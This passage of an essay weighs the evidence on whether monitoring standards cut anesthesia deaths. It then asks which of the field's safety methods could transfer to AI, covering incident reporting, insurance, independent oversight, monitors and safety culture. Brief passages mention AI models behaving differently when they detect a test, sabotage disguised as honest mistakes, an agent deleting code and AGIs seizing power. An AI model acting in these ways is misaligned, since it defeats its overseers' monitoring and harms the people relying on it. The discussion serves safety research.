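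Death certificates are a worse source, because they capture anesthesia's role only if the person filling them in recognizes it and writes it down. Li and colleagues found 2,211 deaths with an anesthesia code over seven years, but anesthesia was the underlying cause in only 241. That works out at roughly 1 per 1.1 million surgical discharges, a third or less of the sole-cause rates from the committees in Australia and the southeastern United States. Certificates can also count deaths that have little to do with surgery. *Disparities and Trends in Anesthesia Mortality in the United States* (Nandwani, Bathala and Guruswamy, 2025) found that the rate rose from 1.01 per million people in 1999 to 4.35 in 2020. Overdoses of anesthetic drugs made up 69 percent of these deaths. The data do not separate overdoses in an operating room from those elsewhere, so I would not read this rise as evidence that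 surgical anesthesia has become four times more dangerous.

### When the fall happened

The international review is the best of these sources for judging the trend, because it applies the same categories to every period. These are its rates for developed countries, in deaths per million anesthetics:

| Deaths counted | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anesthesia the only cause | 357 | 32 | 25 |
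| Anesthesia contributed | 684 | 234 | 85 |
| Any cause around the time of surgery | 10,467 | 1,982 | 1,095 |

Deaths caused by anesthesia alone fell elevenfold between the first and second periods but hardly fell between the second and third, for which the confidence intervals overlap. Deaths to which anesthesia contributed kept falling, by a factor of almost three between the second and third periods. That is a large improvement, but far less than 40- to 60-fold.

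The Institute's two death rates probably use different definitions. Its rate for the 1980s, 200 per million, is close to the review's rate for deaths to which anesthesia contributed. Its later rate, 3 to 5 per million, is close to recent estimates from Australia and the southeastern United States for deaths caused by anesthesia alone. This change of definition would produce an enormous fall even if nothing had changed in the operating room.

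Bainbridge and colleagues concluded that the improvement began before the organized safety efforts of the 1980s. Their time periods are too broad to date the improvement precisely, since the middle one starts before Cooper's first study and ends after the monitoring standards were introduced. They also used crude death rates from studies with differing definitions. Patients' health before surgery worsened over the decades, so the risk to a comparable patient probably fell more than the table shows.

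More recent progress has been slow. Australia's anesthesia death rate was 1 in 53,426 in 2003–2005 and 1 in 63,999 in 2018–2020, and some of that difference may come from changes in which states reported.

### Accidents and insurance after the standards

Harvard's hospitals offer the most direct before-and-after comparison. Islam and Auerbach summarized Eichhorn's results in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government. The insurer's files contained 11 major accidents caused solely by anesthesia among more than a million anesthetics. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, the kind of event the standards targeted. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after Harvard adopted the standards in mid-1985.

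The difference was not statistically significant. The standards were in force for about a quarter of the period, so if they had no effect, two or three of the 11 accidents would on average have happened in that time. Assuming a steady number of operations each year, there would be one or none by chance about one time in five. Harvard had also acted because its losses were high, and an unusually bad run of accidents tends to be followed by a better one even without any intervention.

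Insurance data point the same way but are even harder to interpret. In 1985, during an insurance crisis, the average American anesthesiologist paid $18,112 for malpractice cover. According to a later Medical Economics article on the crisis, that was about 59 percent more, after inflation, than anesthesiologists were paying when the article was published, which implies a real fall of a little over a third. But comparing them with a crisis year makes later premiums look low. Premiums also depend on how often patients sue, how much courts award and how well insurers' investments perform.

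Malpractice claims kept falling long after the standards came in. *Anesthesia-related malpractice claims decrease nearly 50% in 10 years*, from Becker's ASC, reports a 41.4 percent drop between 2005 and 2013. Pulse oximeters had been mandatory since 1989, so their introduction can't explain much of this decline. There could have been fewer injuries, or lawyers could have become less willing to take such cases.

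### Why a trial could not settle it

A randomized trial could, in principle, separate the effect of monitoring from that of other changes. In 1993, Moller and colleagues ran a trial that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have pulse oximetry or not. Islam and Auerbach report that staff detected more episodes of low blood oxygen in the monitored group, but that the groups did not differ in hospital deaths or postoperative complications. A later review by Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, combined this trial with a few much smaller ones and also found no evidence that oximetry improved patients' outcomes.

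The trouble is that anesthetic deaths are far too rare for a trial of this size. Suppose that anesthesia kills 1 patient in 10,000 without a monitor and 1 in 20,000 with it. The usual approximation for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 0.0001 and 0.00005. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So:

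n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.0000000025 ≈ 470,000

The trial would need two groups of about 470,000 patients each. If the starting rate were 1 in 100,000, detecting a halving would take roughly ten times as many.

Moller's trial had about 10,400 patients per group. At the rates in this example, the expected number of anesthetic deaths per group would be 1 without oximetry and 0.5 with it. Deaths from other causes would obscure that difference, because about twenty patients per group would die within two days at the overall rate in Lagasse's hospitals. The trial could therefore have missed the benefit even if oximetry prevented every anesthetic death. Its result is evidence against a large effect on common complications, which happen often enough for such an effect to show up among 20,000 patients.

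Islam and Auerbach thought that an adequate trial might never be feasible, partly because monitoring had already become standard care. Gravenstein (1995), in *Anesthesia Safety*, made the same point with an invented lawsuit. A patient dies under the care of an anesthetist who still uses ether and refuses modern monitors, and the defense lawyer argues that no controlled study has ever shown the newer methods to be safer. Gravenstein used the case to argue that safety decisions about rare disasters have to rest partly on expert judgment, as they do in aviation.

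That is right, but it doesn't make every plausible device worth having. Monitors can also distract staff. In an intensive care study that Islam and Auerbach cite, an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72 percent of alarms led to no change in care. The case for oximetry rests on a clear mechanism, since an oximeter shows dangerous drops in oxygen that staff often fail to notice unaided.

### Other explanations for the fall

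Many other things improved at the same time. Bainbridge and colleagues list better drugs and techniques, training and certification, patient selection, sterilization, antibiotics, blood management and intensive care. The studies they pooled lacked the detail to test any of these explanations. Gottschalk and colleagues credit mainly safety standards and better training, but their selective review of the literature can't separate those causes from the rest.

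In developed countries, deaths from any cause around the time of an operation fell by 45 percent between the 1970s–80s and the 1990s–2000s. Anesthesia plays no part in most such deaths, so its reforms can't account for most of that decline. Better intensive care may also have postponed some deaths beyond the period that researchers counted. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* reports that deaths around the time of emergency operations fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 afterwards, while deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292, which was not a statistically significant change. The two sets of figures come from different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

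Deaths to which anesthesia contributed fell by 64 percent over the same period, faster than deaths in general. This suggests something specific to anesthesia improved. It might have been the monitoring standards, but safer anesthetic drugs, better machines and better-trained anesthetists would produce the same pattern. Some of these overlap with the reforms, since the profession was also trying to improve training and equipment.

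In developing countries, the rate of deaths caused by anesthesia alone went from 101 per million in the 1970s–80s to 141 in the 1990s–2000s. Comparing these countries with those that adopted the reforms would not isolate the reforms' effect, because many of their hospitals also lacked the drugs, staff and intensive care available elsewhere, and their patients may have arrived with more advanced disease.

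The causes of the remaining deaths give a more specific clue to whether the reforms helped. Breathing failures dominated the early American malpractice claims. Of the 30 Australian deaths that reviewers attributed wholly to anesthesia in 2018–2020, 15 followed aspiration, 9 followed severe allergic reactions and none followed a failure to manage the airway. ANZCA says that airway failure used to be a prominent cause and suggests that education and modern airway equipment reduced it. Carbon dioxide monitoring probably helped too, by revealing misplaced tubes, but it can't stop patients from inhaling stomach contents or reacting to a drug.

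## Which of these methods could work for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Writers on AI safety usually take their examples from aviation, nuclear power or aircraft carriers, and seldom from anesthesiology. One exception is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. It cites the Closed Claims Project as evidence that insurers can work together to make an industry safer, and credits the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths and making insurance easier to get. That is probably too generous, since it isn't settled how far deaths fell or how much the claims data contributed.

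Most of the wider argument is about high-reliability organizations, which do hazardous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people who deploy it must together function as such an organization. Staff would report every mistake and anomaly, and share news of near misses widely in the hope of reaching someone who understood them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also recommend learning from these organizations. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) makes a related comparison with oil and gas.

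Gaba (2003), in *Safety First*, offered the high-reliability organization as a model that anesthesiology itself still needed to adopt. He put the death rate per operation, even for healthy patients having routine surgery, at about ten times the rate of fatal accidents per airline departure. He partly blamed the structure of the health care industry. Ten airlines handled more than 95 percent of passenger miles, while some 6,000 hospitals probably had more than 1,000 owners and had little standardization.

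AI is more like the airlines in this respect. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If those three adopted a safety practice, it would spread quickly, but so would a defect in one of their models.

### Learning from incidents

Cooper's group learned mostly from events that had harmed nobody, and AI probably produces many of these too. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine hazardous industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In one hospital study they cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. They suggest letting AI workers, users and outsiders report near misses. They also found general agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

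The best-known AI incident databases rely on the public to submit alleged incidents, which editors filter and publish. Wei and Heim found that these databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat, and that industry and government have not committed to them. A news story about a chatbot's bad advice rarely explains which safeguard failed or whether anyone at the company had seen the problem before. Cooper interviewed people who had been in the operating room. Confidential interviews with the engineers who build and run AI systems would follow that method more closely, and a company could start them without waiting for a law.

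AI incident counts share a weakness with closed claims, because nobody knows how much use produced them. If use grows tenfold while incidents grow fivefold, the incident rate has halved, but a database shows only the fivefold rise. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that people will probably conclude that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. Companies that run models on their own servers could help by publishing how many requests they receive, but nobody can count requests to models that people download and run themselves.

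There is also no agreed way to decide which AI incidents to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organizations define, classify and monitor them differently. Loose definitions also make it easier to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim write that when state laws excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, companies did not report cases where the encryption key was stolen too.

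Who receives safety reports matters as much as what goes into them. Aviation workers in the United States can send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railroads tried a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim think a program for AI could have similarly low participation. AI developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the aviation programs.

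Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, suggest requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and keeping reports of lesser harms voluntary. I think this split is sensible because companies have the strongest reason to hide their worst accidents, and too many compulsory minor reports could make the useful ones hard to find. Few governments have adopted even this limited requirement. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the vast majority of AI deployments were still outside any incident-reporting framework in May 2026.

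Hospitals may be the easiest place to begin, because many already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review deaths and complications. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a version for clinical AI. Reviewers would preserve the facts of a specific error or near miss, work out how the tool and its users produced it, and assign someone to correct the problem. The last step is important because it addresses Gaba's 2003 complaint that health care had paid too much attention to reporting incidents and too little to changing how people worked afterwards. Mui and colleagues leave to future research whether these reviews stop failures from recurring.

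### Insurance

Anesthesiologists acted because malpractice costs were high, and their reforms later lowered their premiums. At Harvard, premiums fell by 66 percent between 1986 and 1991, according to the APSF Newsletter (2024). AI companies and their customers do not yet have such a clear financial incentive. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning that existing cyber or liability policies may cover the losses although insurers never priced them. Insurance premiums can therefore be about the same for a careless company as for a careful one.

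Some insurers have started to exclude AI losses from their policies, which removes much of their reason to study those losses or help prevent them. Insurers may also misjudge how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

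Claims data would also age much faster for AI than it did for anesthesiology. The Closed Claims Project's five-year delay was tolerable because a misplaced breathing tube was just as dangerous at the end of it. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 15 times in five years, a more than 30,000-fold increase. The trend may well slow, but old claims would still describe systems that few people still used. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test AI systems directly and use the scores to help set prices.

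Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers prevent more of it than this carelessness causes. Trout sees the greatest potential for reducing harm in catastrophic risks, which insurance policies typically exclude. One of Trout's proposals would require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. The law would bar "pure captives", insurers that a single company owns to cover itself.

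Harvard's insurer was also a captive, but nine hospitals shared it, which makes it closer to the mutual that Trout favors. Each hospital therefore had a financial interest in preventing accidents at the others. I think this is a more promising precedent for AI than the national claims project, because a shared insurer would need only a few companies to cooperate. Still, Trout works for an AI insurance company, and many of Trout's coauthors on the 2026 report work for insurers or brokers. Their case for more insurance deserves caution because their employers could profit from it.

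### An independent body

The nearest AI counterpart to APSF began in late 2026, when outside evaluators started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It is much narrower than APSF, and the evaluators are limited in what they can see and publish.

These evaluators can examine systems that an outside foundation would never see, but they depend on the company for that access. Limits on publication also matter, because one developer can't learn from a problem that another keeps confidential. APSF took companies' money too, but it had many donors and didn't need any one company's permission to describe a hazard that doctors had reported.

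Wei and Heim suggest the National Transportation Safety Board as another possible model. It investigates American transport accidents but has no regulatory power. Companies join its investigations partly to learn what happened. An AI equivalent would need enough money and expertise to question developers' explanations. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic had secured a $4 billion investment from Amazon alone.

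### Monitors and simulators

A pulse oximeter is useful during almost every anesthetic because a severe drop in blood oxygen is dangerous whatever caused it. AI has no single signal like this, although some kinds of failure are easy to measure. Large technology companies track whether their services are available, how fast they respond and whether they lose data. *Unsafe at any AUC* presents this work, known as site reliability engineering, as proof that software companies can manage risk. Leaders set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept, and agree in advance to delay new features if a service exceeds it.

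A chatbot can meet every target for speed and availability while giving someone dangerous medical advice. Developers also test models for harmful answers, but *Unsafe at any AUC* argues against treating good scores as proof of safety. The scores measure only the model, but harm also depends on who uses it, what it is connected to and how the organization responds when something goes wrong.

Even blood oxygen readings can be unreliable, because most pulse oximeters are far less accurate on darker skin. The FDA issued a formal alert about this only in 2021, 32 years after the ASA made the devices mandatory. Anyone writing AI monitoring standards should find out where a measurement fails before requiring it everywhere.

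A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a patient's blood oxygen does not change because an oximeter is measuring it. One answer is to monitor models in ordinary use, as anesthetists monitor every patient. A model that behaved well only when observed would then have to behave well all the time. This works only for misconduct that the monitor can recognize, and subtle sabotage may look like an honest mistake.

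The 1986 monitoring standards also required a qualified person to stay in the room. A similar measure for AI is to assign a human supervisor, but the supervisor's work is different. An anesthetist is busy treating the patient, while people who only watch automation tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's automated system failed to recognize the victim, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

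Simulation transfers to AI more easily when it trains people than when it tests models, because a drill for staff works even if the model can tell a test from real use. A trainee anesthetist knows that the mannequin is not a patient and still learns to handle a crisis. AI companies can rehearse how staff would notice a failing system, shut it down and warn customers. Some software companies already practice "chaos engineering", in which operators cause faults in live systems on purpose to see whether they and their colleagues can recover.

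### Disagreement, competition and culture

Anesthesiologists argued about monitors, but all agreed that they should keep patients from suffocating. People who work on AI disagree even about which harms matter most. *Unsafe at any AUC* dismisses talk of apocalyptic future AI as a distraction from the risks of real systems, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that developers need new safety practices to prevent catastrophes.

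People can investigate a fraud or find out why an AI agent deleted a company's code without settling this dispute. The dispute causes more trouble when a developer decides which research to fund. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of "safetywashing" and says that safety research should improve safety relative to a model's general abilities. Otherwise, a company could describe ordinary product improvements as safety work.

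Another objection is that AI research lacks the routines and quick feedback that safety habits usually depend on. An anesthetist repeats the same checks with every patient and may learn within minutes that something is wrong. A researcher trying a new way to train a model has no equivalent checklist, and any harm may appear months later and affect strangers. I think this is a good reason not to copy hospital checklists into research. The objection applies less to deployment, where companies repeatedly release updates, give agents access to files and respond to complaints. Those tasks can have standard checks, and staff can often see the results quickly.

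Commercial pressure could cause even a well-designed safety check to fail. Gaba described "production pressure" in operating rooms, where the demand for speed is easier to notice than a slight increase in danger. High-reliability organizations counter it by allowing even the most junior person to stop work over a credible threat. *Unsafe at any AUC* adds that this works only if leaders have already agreed to accept the short-term loss.

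That loss may be larger in AI. An anesthetist who delays an operation to check the oxygen supply annoys the surgeon but probably doesn't send patients to another hospital. A developer that delays a model can lose customers to a rival. Some pressure favors safety, because sought-after researchers can leave a company they think neglects it. When safety also conflicts with a company's long-term interests, *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that the constraint has to come from outside, for example through regulation. Anesthesiology didn't rely on goodwill alone either, since pressure from an insurer lay behind Harvard's standards.

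A company could copy anesthesiology's committees, reports and drills and still lack a safety culture if it ignored the findings. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not sincere. The anesthesia reformers gave people specific duties that were hard to ignore in court, rather than trying to change attitudes directly. AI companies could similarly decide which test results will stop a release and who has the authority to stop it.

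### Catastrophes that allow no second attempt

Anesthesiology's methods fit frequent, observable harms, such as bad medical advice, fraud and deleted files. A company can investigate these cases, change something and check whether the rate falls. The comparison is much weaker for a rare catastrophe. The Closed Claims reviewers could study dozens of cases of misplaced tubes, but if the first AI catastrophe left nobody able to respond, nobody could use its lessons to prevent a second.

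*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, addresses this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. In high-reliability engineering, a team specifies exactly what a device must do and the conditions it will face, then builds a detailed model of how the device works and runs many tests to look for anything the model has missed. Byrnes's former colleagues used this approach for a component of the Parker Solar Probe, and the component worked the first time the probe entered the sun's outer atmosphere.

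Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company, because much of the AGI's value would come from doing things that no one had thought of. Yet Byrnes thinks developers need the same depth of understanding, because the first AGIs with a real opportunity to seize power would have to make acceptable decisions without a trial run. Byrnes concludes that developers must find some equivalent of these engineering methods and are nowhere near having one.

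Byrnes argues that even if AI improves gradually, correcting small failures before the stakes become high may not be enough, because conditions may still change too much between testing and use. For example, a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. Other commenters on the essay were more hopeful. One thought that very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking, would still be a big part of the solution. Another suggested that the many AI systems in a data center could check one another, so that no single system would have to be perfect. That would help if the systems failed independently, but copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

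Near misses could still give some warning if they start the same way as disasters, which Cooper's method depended on. Some AI catastrophes might start with familiar failures, such as an agent with too much access or a safeguard that someone switched off to save time. Others might require abilities that no current system has, and today's incident reports would reveal little about those.
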